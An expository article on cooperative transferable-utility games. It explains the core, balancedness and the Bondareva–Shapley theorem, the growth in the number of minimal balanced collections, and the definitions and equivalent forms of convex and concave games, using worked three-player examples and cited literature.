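# Convex and concave cooperative games: when they guarantee a non-empty core or anti-core

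## Games, allocations and the core

A cooperative game is convex if a player always adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group inside it, and concave if a player always adds at most as much. Both classes matter because they guarantee stable ways to divide earnings or costs. People who earn more together than apart still have to divide what they earn, and a group that receives less than it could earn by itself has a reason to leave. The core of a game is the set of divisions that give no group such a reason. Some games have an empty core, but convex games never do. Concave games always have a non-empty anti-core, the mirror image of the core, which is the natural notion when players share a cost.

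### Players, coalitions and worths

Most of game theory starts from the moves open to each player and works out how players who choose separately will act. Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements before anyone moves, and starts from what each group could earn if its members agreed. According to *Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, Robert Aumann and others see no other difference between the two branches.

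A transferable-utility game, from here on a game, consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of N. The subsets are called coalitions, and N itself is the grand coalition. The worth v(S) of a coalition S is the amount of money its members can secure by themselves, however they then divide it. The empty coalition has worth 0 by convention, so a game with three players is specified by seven numbers and a game with ten players by 1,023.

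Describing each coalition S by a single number, v(S), assumes that its members can transfer value among themselves at a constant rate, as they can with money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this assumption in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded the field, because it made calculation far easier. Many economists of the 1950s objected. Martin Shubik, a graduate student at Princeton at the time, recalls in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (1992) their complaint that the theory needed a magic "utility pill". The single number also assumes that outsiders cannot change what S earns. This is reasonable for a group that trades only among its own members, but doubtful for a group of firms whose rivals can flood the market, since v(S) then depends on a guess about what the rivals would do.

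*Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2017) gives the example of a firm whose profit depends on how many workers it hires. Workers without the firm produce nothing. Suppose there are two workers, A and B, and the firm's profit is 6 with one of them and 10 with both. Then the coalition of the firm and either worker is worth 6, the grand coalition of all three is worth 10, and every other coalition is worth 0.

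The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not include him is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the worth rises when he joins. It depends on who is already in S. Worker A adds nothing to worker B, 6 to the firm alone, and 4 to the firm and worker B together. If the players enter one at a time, their marginal contributions always add up to v(N), because each is measured from the worth reached after the previous player entered. If the firm enters first, then A, then B, the contributions are 0, 6 and 4, which add up to 10.

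### Dividing the worth of the grand coalition

An allocation is a vector x with one payoff for each player. Write x(S) for the sum of the payoffs of the members of S. The core consists of all allocations that satisfy two conditions:

- x(N) = v(N), so that the players divide exactly what the grand coalition earns;
- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so that each coalition receives at least what it could secure by itself.

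The condition that x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S means that no coalition can do better alone. If x(S) < v(S), the members of S can leave, earn v(S), give each member his old payoff and split the difference equally, so that all of them are better off. Game theorists then say that S blocks the allocation. If x(S) ≥ v(S), the members of S cannot all gain by leaving, because the payoffs they would need add up to more than S can earn.

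In the firm's game, the firm and worker A must together receive at least 6 of the total 10, so worker B can receive at most 4. By the same argument, worker A can receive at most 4. The core therefore contains every allocation that pays each worker between 0 and 4 and leaves the rest to the firm, whose share ranges from 2 to 10. The core does not determine which of these allocations to choose.

The limit of 4 is what each worker adds when he joins the other two players. In any core allocation of any game, the players other than i together receive at least v(N∖{i}), the worth of the grand coalition without him, so player i receives at most v(N) − v(N∖{i}), his marginal contribution to everyone else. Paying people what they add on arrival can therefore produce an allocation outside the core. With the entry order firm, A, B, worker A would receive 6, two more than his limit, and the firm and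 worker B would have 4 between them when they could earn 6 without him.

The definition of the core does not specify how coalitions form or who proposes what. In 1994 Motty Perry and Philip Reny described such a process as a bargaining game, which Manea sets out. Players propose coalitions and divisions, accept or ignore proposals, and leave when they are satisfied. If no player relies on a threat he would not carry out, and players respond only to the current proposals and to who is still present, every equilibrium outcome lies in the core. The game is stylised, however, in that players lose nothing by waiting.

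### When cooperation of everyone is best

In an additive game, the worth of every coalition is the sum of its members' individual worths, so a player adds the same amount to any coalition he joins. The core contains exactly one allocation, which gives each player his individual worth. No player can receive less in the core, and since these worths add up to the total, no player can receive more unless another receives less.

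A game is superadditive if any two disjoint coalitions S and T are worth at least as much together as apart, that is, if v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). This is a mild requirement. Two groups that merge can usually go on doing what they did before, so merging should not reduce their total worth. In a superadditive game, merging several groups one after another never lowers the total, so no way of splitting up the players is worth more than the grand coalition.

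A game needs that last property to have a non-empty core. If the players could split into separate groups with a combined worth above v(N), a core allocation would have to pay each group at least its worth, and these payments would exceed the money available. Superadditivity is a slightly stronger condition, and a game can lack it and still have a non-empty core. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) mentions a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 2, 5 and 8, and all three are worth 10. This game is not superadditive, because players 1 and 2 are worth 3 in total apart but only 2 together. Yet the allocation (1, 4, 5) is in the core, since it gives each of the six smaller coalitions at least its worth.

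With two players, the core is non-empty exactly when the game is superadditive. Let player 1 be worth p alone, player 2 be worth q alone, and the two together be worth 1. A core allocation must give them at least p and q out of a total of 1, which is possible exactly when p + q ≤ 1, and that inequality is superadditivity. With three players, superadditivity is no longer enough: working together can be best for the group as a whole even though no division of the gains keeps everyone in.

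### Three players and one parameter

The running example is a three-player game in which each player alone is worth 0, each pair is worth a, and all three together are worth 1. The notes from Ohio State University present it as a version of the three-player majority game.

The game is superadditive exactly when 0 ≤ a ≤ 1. With three players, two disjoint non-empty coalitions must be either two single players or a single player and a pair. Two single players are worth 0 separately and a together, so superadditivity requires a ≥ 0. A single player and a pair are worth a separately and 1 together, so it also requires a ≤ 1.

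Dehez and Pacini show that any three-player game can be rescaled so that each single player is worth 0 and the grand coalition is worth 1, provided that the grand coalition is worth more than the three single worths combined. The method subtracts from each coalition's worth the single worths of its members, then divides by the surplus that remains for the grand coalition. One of their examples has single worths 25, 15 and 20, pair worths 40, 69 and 66 (in the same order of pairs as before), and a total of 100. The single worths add up to 60, so the surplus is 40. The pair {1,2} has no surplus, {1,3} has 24 and {2,3} has 31, and dividing by 40 gives 0, 0.6 and 0.775. Allocations translate in the same way, and a core allocation of one game becomes a core allocation of the other. The real restriction in the running example is that all three pairs have the same worth.

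An allocation (x₁, x₂, x₃) is in the core if the payoffs add up to 1, none of them is negative, and every pair receives at least a. Players 1 and 2 together receive 1 − x₃, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ a means x₃ ≤ 1 − a. The same holds for the other pairs. The core therefore consists of all ways to divide 1 in which each payoff is between 0 and 1 − a.

For a = 0.5, a core allocation can give each player at most 0.5. The equal division is in the core, and so is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The allocation (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is not, because players 2 and 3 would receive 0.4 in total but could earn 0.5 without player 1.

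Now let a = 0.8. The game is still superadditive, and the grand coalition still earns more than a pair and the remaining player do separately, 1 against 0.8. But each player can now receive at most 0.2, so the three payoffs add up to at most 0.6. The players have to divide 1, so the core is empty. The pairs' payoffs also show this. Each of the three pairs must receive at least 0.8, which makes at least 2.4 in all, but each player belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' payoffs add up to only twice the total payoff, or 2.

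The players can keep moving from one proposal to the next without settling. If they start with a third each, players 1 and 2 have two thirds between them but can earn 0.8 as a pair, so they leave and take 0.4 each, and player 3 gets nothing. Player 3 then offers player 2 a partnership that gives player 2 0.5 and player 3 0.3, and player 2 accepts. Player 1, who now has nothing, offers player 3 an even split of 0.8. Each of these pairs earns 0.2 less than all three players could together, so the partners may well bring the third player back, with 0.45 for each of them and 0.1 for him. But players 1 and 2 then have only 0.55 between them, so they can gain by leaving again. In Perry and Reny's bargaining game, an empty core means that no equilibrium of the kind described above exists.

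The same problem arises with values other than 0.8. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives this example with pairs worth 3/4, where the three limits of 1/4 add up to 3/4. In the plain majority game, where any two players control the whole amount, a is 1 and no player may receive anything. The exact threshold is a = 2/3, which follows from the test in the next section.

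A subgame consists of a coalition and its subsets, with their worths unchanged. In the subgame of players 1 and 2, each player alone has worth 0 and the pair has worth 0.8, so the core contains every division of 0.8 that gives neither player a negative amount. The same is true of the other two pairs. Every two-player subgame therefore has a non-empty core, and the conflict arises only when all three players must agree on a division.

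The games with a = 0.5 and a = 0.8 differ in how worth grows as players join. In both, the first player adds nothing. At a = 0.5, the second and third players each add 0.5. At a = 0.8, the second adds 0.8 and the third only 0.2, so a pair already has most of the total worth and gains little by admitting the third player. Superadditivity does not distinguish the two games, since it requires only that merging disjoint coalitions never reduces their combined worth. Ensuring a non-empty core therefore requires a further property of the worths.

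### The origin of the core and of convex games

The core emerged at Princeton in the early 1950s from work on the stable set, von Neumann and Morgenstern's more intricate solution concept. Donald Gillies studied the intersection of stable sets in his 1953 doctoral thesis. Dehez and Pacini credit him with introducing the core, and Lloyd Shapley with establishing it in 1955 as a solution concept in its own right. However, Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley was the first to define it, and Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, cites Aumann's remark that Shapley had developed it in lectures at Princeton in the fall of 1953. Shubik, who took part in the conversations about the core, believes that Shapley chose the name, and remembers pointing out that the economist Francis Edgeworth had had essentially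 the same idea in 1881. Shapley (1965) introduced convex games in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and showed that their cores have an especially regular structure. He presented the work at a conference in Princeton that year and published it in 1971 as *Cores of convex games*. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1967), in *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games*, had already built on the memorandum's result that a convex game always has a non-empty core.

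## Balancedness, the exact test for a non-empty core

We showed that the core is empty when each pair is worth 0.8 by adding up the pairs' payoffs, which works because every player belongs to the same number of pairs. The same argument works for some other families of coalitions if we give each coalition a suitable weight. Whenever a game's core is empty, a weighted sum of this kind can prove it.

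### Balanced collections

A collection of non-empty coalitions is balanced if its coalitions can be given positive weights such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Any partition of the players is balanced with weights of 1, since each player belongs to exactly one of its groups. The three pairs among three players are balanced with weights of 1/2. With four players, the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4} are balanced with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 for player 1 and 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 for each of the others. With three players, the coalitions {1,2} and {1,3} are not balanced, because player 2 would need a weight of 1 on {1,2} and player 3 a weight of 1 on {1,3}, which gives player 1 a sum of 2.

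The weights can be read as shares of time. Suppose each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions he belongs to. If all members of S give it the fraction λ_S of their time, S earns λ_S v(S). A balanced collection with its weights is then a timetable that uses up every player's time exactly, and the players earn Σ λ_S v(S) in total, summed over the coalitions in the collection. In the game with a = 0.8, each player can spend half his time with each of the other two. Each pair then earns 0.4, so the three pairs earn 1.2 in total, compared with 1 when all three players work together. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, describe players who divide themselves among activities in this way, and credit the idea to letters from D. Cantor and M. Maschler in 1962.

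A game is balanced if no timetable yields more than v(N), that is, if

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced collection and every choice of its weights. The players need not be able to carry out the timetable. Three parties who vote once on how to split a sum cannot form three different majorities for half the time each. The condition is a test on the numbers v(S), and it applies whether or not time is divisible.

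### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

A game has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced. Olga Bondareva published a proof in a Russian journal in 1963. Shapley (1967) proved it independently in *On balanced sets and cores*, which had appeared as a RAND memorandum in 1965.

One direction needs only the counting argument. Let x be a core allocation, and take any balanced collection with weights λ_S. Since x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition,

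Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ Σ λ_S x(S) = x(N) = v(N).

The first equality holds because player i's payoff appears in the sum once for each coalition containing i, and the weights of those coalitions add up to 1. A game with a non-empty core is therefore balanced.

The converse is harder, because it has to produce an allocation out of inequalities that do not mention one. The proof uses linear programming, the theory of minimising or maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Consider the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition:

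minimise x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every non-empty coalition S.

Giving every player a large enough payoff satisfies the constraints. One constraint is x(N) ≥ v(N), so the minimum exists and is at least v(N). If the minimum equals v(N), any x that attains it is a core allocation. Conversely, any core allocation meets the constraints with x(N) = v(N), so it attains the minimum. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the minimum is v(N).

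Now choose a weight λ_S ≥ 0 for each coalition, multiply each constraint by its weight and add the results. This gives Σ λ_S x(S) ≥ Σ λ_S v(S). The left side equals x(N) for every x exactly when, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing him add up to 1. With such weights, the right side is a lower bound on the total payment. Finding the best of these bounds is a second linear program, the dual of the first:

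maximise Σ λ_S v(S) subject to Σ_{S∋i} λ_S = 1 for every player i, and λ_S ≥ 0 for every S.

The sum in the constraint runs over the coalitions that contain i. The coalitions with positive weight form a balanced collection, so the dual's maximum is the most that any timetable can yield. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, this maximum equals the minimum of the first program. The timetable in which everyone spends all their time in N yields v(N), so the maximum is never below v(N). It equals v(N) exactly when no timetable yields more, that is, when the game is balanced.

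For a = 0.8 both programs have the value 1.2. Paying each player 0.4 satisfies every pair, and the half-time timetable proves that no smaller total does. An outsider could therefore keep all three players together by adding 0.2 to their 1.

The theorem also makes it easy to check a claim about whether a particular game's core is empty. An allocation of v(N) that gives every coalition at least its worth proves that the core is non-empty, and a single balanced collection whose weighted worths sum to more than v(N) proves that it is empty.

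### Why minimal collections are enough

A balanced collection is minimal if it contains no smaller balanced collection. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, notes that a balanced collection is minimal exactly when its weights are unique, and that a minimal one has at most n members.

Only the minimal balanced collections need checking. Suppose a balanced collection with weights λ contains a smaller one with weights μ, and set μ to 0 on the coalitions outside the smaller one. Subtract from λ the largest multiple tμ that leaves no weight negative, which removes at least one coalition. The number t is less than 1, because otherwise λ would be at least μ everywhere, and since both give every player a sum of 1, they would be equal. But they differ on the coalitions outside the smaller collection. Dividing the remaining weights by 1 − t gives balanced weights ν on a collection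 with fewer members, and λ = tμ + (1 − t)ν. The weighted worth under λ is therefore a weighted average of those under μ and ν, so it can exceed v(N) only if one of them does. Repeating this step leads to minimal collections after finitely many rounds.

With three players there are six minimal balanced collections:

| Collection | Weights | Condition | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 each | v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) ≤ v(N) | 0 ≤ 1 |
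| {1}, {2,3} | 1 each | v({1}) + v({2,3}) ≤ v(N) | a ≤ 1 |
| {2}, {1,3} | 1 each | v({2}) + v({1,3}) ≤ v(N) | a ≤ 1 |
| {3}, {1,2} | 1 each | v({3}) + v({1,2}) ≤ v(N) | a ≤ 1 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 each | ½[v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3})] ≤ v(N) | 3a/2 ≤ 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | v(N) ≤ v(N) | 1 ≤ 1 |

The strictest balancedness condition for the running example is 3a/2 ≤ 1, so its core is non-empty exactly when a ≤ 2/3. The limit on individual payoffs gives the same threshold. Each payoff is at most 1 − a, so the three payoffs can sum to 1 only if 3(1 − a) ≥ 1.

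Every collection in the table except the three pairs is a partition, and superadditivity already implies the conditions for partitions. A superadditive three-player game therefore has a non-empty core exactly when the worths of its pairs add up to at most 2v(N). Dehez and Pacini's game, with pair worths of 40, 69 and 66 and v(N) = 100, satisfies this condition because 175 is less than 200. Shapley and Shubik state that for any superadditive game, only minimal collections without disjoint members matter. This is because two disjoint coalitions can merge for as long as both are active, and superadditivity ensures that they lose nothing by merging. With four players, this reduces the number of collections to check, not counting {N}, from 42 to 11.

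A larger example shows that even a small violation empties the core. Suppose n members of an expedition have found a treasure, and it takes two people to carry one piece home. A coalition is worth half its size, rounded down. If n is odd, weights of 1/(n − 1) on every pair are balanced, because each player belongs to n − 1 pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the weighted sum of their worths is n/2. The whole expedition can carry only (n − 1)/2 pieces, so the core is empty. With 101 members, the shortfall is half a piece out of fifty. If n is even and at least 4, the core contains only the equal division, half a piece each.

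With five members, the collection of all ten pairs is balanced but not minimal, because it contains a smaller balanced collection made up of the three pairs among players 1, 2 and 3 and the pair {4,5}. Weights of 1/2 on the first three pairs and 1 on {4,5} give 3/2 + 1 = 5/2, the same total as all ten pairs. *Combinatorics of Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) cites a general rule for collections of pairs. If each pair is drawn as a line between two players, the collection is balanced and minimal exactly when the drawing splits into separate single lines and closed loops with an odd number of players. The odd loops cause the expedition's difficulty, since the single lines alone form a partition.

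### Totally balanced games

Balancedness concerns only the grand coalition, so a balanced game can have a subgame with an empty core. A game is totally balanced if every subgame is balanced. The running example is totally balanced for a between 0 and 2/3. If a is negative, the whole game still has a non-empty core, but a two-player subgame does not, because the two players would do better apart than as a pair.

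Shapley and Shubik give a four-player example in which the failure is less obvious. Single players are worth 0, each pair among players 1, 2 and 3 is worth 1, each pair with player 4 is worth 0, every group of three is worth 1, and all four are worth 2. Giving each player 1/2 is a core allocation. But the subgame of players 1, 2 and 3 is the majority game, whose core is empty. Player 4 makes a stable division possible because he adds 1 to the value of the other three together but nothing to any pair of them.

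They also prove that the totally balanced games are exactly the games that arise from markets. In these markets, traders exchange divisible goods and money, and each has a continuous, concave utility function, so a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the same mixture of their values. For any balanced collection, suppose each coalition finds its best exchange of goods, and each trader then receives the average of the bundles he would hold in his coalitions, weighted by the balancing weights. The traders' initial goods are just enough for this, and by concavity each trader values his average bundle at least as much as the weighted average of his values in the coalitions. All the traders together can therefore do at least as well as any timetable, and the same holds within any smaller group.

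The converse starts from a game and treats each player's time as a good. Shapley and Shubik define the cover of a game by replacing each coalition's worth with the most its members could earn by dividing their time among its subsets. A game is balanced exactly when its cover has the same v(N), and totally balanced exactly when it equals its cover. For a = 0.8, the cover raises v(N) to 1.2 and changes nothing else.

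### The shape of the set of balanced games

A game with n players is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 worths, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025) show in *On the set of balanced games* that the balanced games form a cone with flat sides in this space. Multiplying a balanced game by a positive number, or adding two balanced games, gives another balanced game. The cone has no tip because it contains the whole n-dimensional space of additive games. Adding an additive game to v only shifts each core allocation by the single-player worths of the added game.

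Each minimal balanced collection other than {N} contributes one flat side, or facet, so the seven-dimensional cone for three players has five facets. For each condition, some game violates it but satisfies all the others.

The cone of balanced games is much simpler to describe by the directions that generate it. There are 2ⁿ + 2n − 2 of them, which makes 12 for three players. If x is a core allocation of v, then v(S) is at most x(S) for every coalition and equal to it for N. A balanced game is therefore an additive game with the worths of some coalitions other than N lowered. The additive games account for 2n directions, a positive and a negative one for each player, and the lowering accounts for one direction for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 smaller coalitions. The running example with a = 0.5 comes from the additive game with single worths of 1/3 by lowering the singles to 0 and the pairs from 2/3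 to 0.5.

The size of a game's core depends on where the game lies in the cone. Inside the cone, where every condition holds as a strict inequality, the core has the full n − 1 dimensions. On a facet whose collection has n members, the core is a single point. The three pairs form such a collection, and at a = 2/3 the only core allocation gives each player a third. On a facet whose collection has fewer members, such as the one where v({1}) + v({2,3}) = v(N), the core is generally larger than a point.

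Garcia-Segador and colleagues also examined the balanced games with v(N) = 1 and no negative worths. These form a bounded body whose corners are all games with worths of 0 and 1. Such a game is a corner exactly when some player belongs to every coalition worth 1. There are 19 corners for three players, 471 for four and 162,631 for five. The running example with a = 2/3 is the equal average of three corners, one for each player, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains that player and at least one other. The majority game is not a corner, since no player belongs to all three pairs.

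When a game's core is empty, this geometry suggests looking for the nearest balanced game. *On the closest balanced game* (2026) proposes finding it by ordinary Euclidean distance and using its core as the solution. With v(N) held at 1, the nearest balanced game to the running example with a = 0.8 has pairs worth 2/3, and the players divide the money equally. The paper's algorithm runs for up to 20 players.

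### How fast the number of collections grows

In *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023) listed all minimal balanced collections for up to seven players. They used a method that Bezalel Peleg had described but, as far as they knew, nobody had programmed. It builds the collections for n + 1 players from those for n by inserting the new player in every admissible way.

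| Players | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 42 |
| 5 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 132,422,036 |

The computation took about four minutes for six players and 63 hours for seven. Only 877 of the collections for seven players are partitions, so superadditivity directly covers a tiny part of the list. Most of the others have as many members as a minimal collection can have. For six players, Bludov and Zuev found that 179,312 of the 200,214 collections have six members.

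The list of minimal balanced collections depends on the number of players and not on the worths, so one list works for every game of that size. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues checked 5,000 random six-player games against their stored list in 0.96 seconds, while a standard linear programming method took 24.85 seconds. The lists become impractically long as the number of players n grows, because Bludov and Zuev proved that the number of minimal balanced collections is greater than 0.288 · 2^((n−1)²)/n!, which is already more than 10¹⁷ for ten players.

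A computer can still test a single ten-player game, because the linear program that minimises x(N) has only 1,023 constraints. The growth in the number of collections matters more for proofs. To prove that every game of some kind has a non-empty core, whatever the number of players, an economist cannot check the collections one by one, and most of them have no simple description. Convexity is a sufficient condition that avoids the collections because it refers only to the worths. For seven players it consists of 672 inequalities, each with only four worths.

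## Convex and concave games defined by marginal contributions

Take a player i and two coalitions S and T that do not include him, with S a subset of T. A game is convex if

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

for every such i, S and T, and concave if the opposite inequality always holds. In a convex game, a newcomer adds at least as much to a coalition as he would have added before its latest members joined. Shapley described this as an incentive to join that increases as the coalition grows. In a concave game, the more players are already there, the less a newcomer adds, or at least he never adds more.

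Andreescu and Šunić (2007), in *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games*, use a convex game with four players. Single players are worth 0. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} are worth 2, {1,4} is worth 0, and the other three pairs are worth 1. The coalition {1,2,3} is worth 4, every other group of three is worth 3, and all four players are worth 6. Player 2 adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to {3}, 2 to {1,3}, and 3 to {1,3,4}. Player 2 also adds 3 to {1,4}, more than to {1,3}. This is consistent with convexity, which only compares a player's contributions to two coalitions when one contains the other.

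Concave games often describe costs. Suppose a courier pays 1 for each town he visits, so the cost of a group of customers is the number of towns they live in. A customer adds 1 if nobody in the group lives in his town and 0 otherwise, so his contribution never rises as the group grows. In some concave games, contributions can become negative. One example in *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) counts the links between a set of points in a network and the points outside it. A point that joins the set adds 1 to the count for each neighbour outside the set and subtracts 1 for each neighbour inside. Its contribution therefore falls as more of its neighbours join, and the last point to join subtracts 1 for every neighbour it has.

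### Two equivalent forms

The definition concerns one newcomer at a time, but it implies the same thing about groups. A game is convex exactly when

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T)

for all coalitions S and T, whether or not one contains the other. Many authors use this inequality as the definition.

To derive it, start from the two coalitions S ∩ T and T, and let the members of S who are not in T join both of them, one at a time and in the same order. At each step, the coalition that grew from T contains the one that grew from S ∩ T, so the next player adds at least as much to it. Summing over all the steps gives

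v(S) − v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) − v(T),

which is the inequality above with its terms rearranged. For the converse, let S be a subset of T and let i be outside T. Apply the inequality to the coalitions S ∪ {i} and T. Their union is T ∪ {i} and their intersection is S, so v(S ∪ {i}) + v(T) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) + v(S), and this is the definition.

The other form is the easiest to check. It compares what player i adds to S with what he adds after just one more player, j, has joined:

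v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}).

A game is convex if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S and any two distinct players i and j outside S. This is the special case of the definition in which T is S ∪ {j}. It is enough because any larger T can be reached from S by adding players one at a time, and i's contribution does not fall at any step. Rearranging the inequality gives v(S ∪ {i}) + v(S ∪ {j}) ≤ v(S ∪ {i, j}) + v(S), which stays the same if i and j swap places. So if j's presence never lowers i's contribution, i's presence never lowers j's.

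All of these arguments work for concave games with the inequality signs reversed. Equivalently, a game v is concave exactly when −v is convex.

### Counting the inequalities

The two-player form has one inequality for each pair {i, j} and each coalition S of the other n − 2 players. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2^(n−2) coalitions for each, which makes n(n − 1)2^(n−3) inequalities. The other two forms need many more comparisons, even without the trivial ones in which the two sides are always equal:

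| Players | Two-player form | Definition | Union and intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 76 | 55 |
| 10 | 11,520 | 191,710 | 465,751 |

The two-player list cannot be shortened. Studený (2016) notes in *Basic facts concerning extreme supermodular functions* that each inequality in the list defines a facet of the set of convex games, so for each one there is a game that violates it and satisfies all the others. The firm with two workers violates only one of the six inequalities, because worker A adds 6 to the firm alone but only 4 once worker B is there. The game is therefore not convex, although its core is not empty.

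### The running example

In the running example, single players are worth 0, pairs are worth a and all three players are worth 1. If S is empty, the two-player inequality is 0 + 0 ≤ a + 0. If S contains the third player, it is a + a ≤ 1 + 0. These inequalities are the same for every pair of players, so the game is convex exactly when 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2.

The three players add 0, a and 1 − a as they enter, so the third adds less than the second when a exceeds 1/2. For a between 1/2 and 2/3, the game is not convex but its core is non-empty, so convexity is a stricter condition than balancedness. The game is never concave, because that would require both a ≤ 0 and a ≥ 1/2.

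A three-player game in which single players are worth 0 and all three together are worth 1 is convex exactly when no pair has a negative worth and no two pairs have worths that add up to more than 1. Dehez and Pacini's rescaled example is not convex because its pairs are worth 0, 0.6 and 0.775, and the last two add up to 1.375.

Andreescu and Šunić give a test that needs no rescaling. Write vᵢ for what player i earns alone and mᵢ for what he adds to the other two. A three-player game is convex exactly when

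vᵢ + vⱼ + mₖ ≤ v(N) ≤ mᵢ + mⱼ + vₖ

for every way of labelling the players i, j and k. To see why, let j enter first, then i, then k. The total v(N) is then vⱼ, plus what i adds to j, plus mₖ. Convexity requires what i adds to j to lie between vᵢ and mᵢ. Replacing it with vᵢ gives the left-hand inequality, and replacing it with mᵢ gives the right-hand one. In Dehez and Pacini's example before rescaling, players 1 and 2 add 34 and 31 to the other two, and player 3 earns 20 alone. These add up to 85, less than the total of 100, so the right-hand inequality fails.

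### Games that depend only on size

Suppose the worth of a coalition depends only on how many members it has, so that v(S) = f(s) for a coalition of s players, with f(0) = 0. The two-player inequality becomes

f(s + 1) − f(s) ≤ f(s + 2) − f(s + 1).

The game is therefore convex exactly when the increments of f never fall, and concave exactly when they never rise. With ten players, this leaves nine inequalities to check, one for each s from 0 to 8.

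If a telephone network is worth 1 for each pair of subscribers it connects, a new subscriber adds 1 for each existing subscriber. The increments are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the game is convex. In the treasure expedition, where each piece takes two people to carry, the increments are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so the game is neither convex nor concave.

The same idea covers players of unequal size. Let each player i bring an amount wᵢ ≥ 0 of some resource, and let a coalition with total w earn g(w), where g is an ordinary convex function with g(0) = 0. When player i joins, the coalition's worth increases by the rise of g over an interval of length wᵢ. As the coalition grows, this interval moves to the right, where a convex function rises at least as much, so the game is convex. For example, if g(w) = w² and players 1, 2 and 3 bring amounts of 1, 2 and 3, player 1 adds 1 alone, 5 to player 2, 7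 to player 3 and 11 to both.

*Convex Analysis and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2010) contains the corresponding result for concave functions and concave games. It also contains a converse, that g must be concave if the game is concave whatever amounts the players bring. Concavity for one set of amounts is not enough, because a single game depends on g at only a few points.

### Convexity and superadditivity

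Every convex game is superadditive. If S and T are disjoint, their intersection is the empty coalition, which is worth 0, so the convexity inequality v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) reduces to v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T), the definition of superadditivity.

The reverse is false, as the running example shows for a between 1/2 and 1. Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, describe how the case a = 1 can arise when players pool their budgets to buy items that cannot be divided. Suppose the only item is too expensive for one player but not for two. The second player to join then adds the full value of the item, and the third adds nothing. In their model, the game is always superadditive if coalitions may combine their members' budgets and capacities in full, because two groups that merge can still carry out both of their old plans. The single-item example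 shows that such a game need not be convex.

Convexity is in fact superadditivity applied at every stage of a coalition's growth. Suppose the members of S have already joined, and let A and B be two disjoint groups of outsiders. Applying the union and intersection inequality to S ∪ A and S ∪ B gives

[v(S ∪ A) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ B) − v(S)] ≤ v(S ∪ A ∪ B) − v(S).

Two groups that join S together therefore add at least as much as the sum of what each would add by joining S without the other. Superadditivity requires this only when S is empty. In the running example with a = 0.8, players 2 and 3 add nothing separately and 0.8 together when S is empty. When S contains only player 1, they add 0.8 each separately but only 1 together.

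### Two meanings of "convex"

Studený and Kroupa (2014) explain in *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* that game theorists took the name "convex" from convex functions of one variable. The slope of such a function never falls as the variable increases, just as a player's marginal contribution in a convex game never falls as the coalition grows. This differs from the convexity of a set, which means that the set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The core of any game is a convex set, even if the game is not convex, because any weighted average of two allocations that give every coalition at least its worth also does so.

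Researchers in optimisation call a convex game a supermodular function and a concave game a submodular function. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (Tiwary, 2026) lists "2-monotone" as a third name for a convex game. The terms may cause confusion because of the Lovász extension, which turns a game into a function of continuous variables.

Suppose each player i has an amount of time yᵢ between 0 and 1. All players with any time start working together, and each leaves when their time runs out. At every moment, the players still working earn their coalition's worth per unit of time. The Lovász extension is the total they earn. If player 1 has one unit of time, player 2 has half a unit and player 3 has none, players 1 and 2 work together for half a unit, and player 1 then works alone for the other half. In the running example, the total is a/2. If every player has either 0 or 1 unit,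 the extension is the worth of the coalition of players who have 1.

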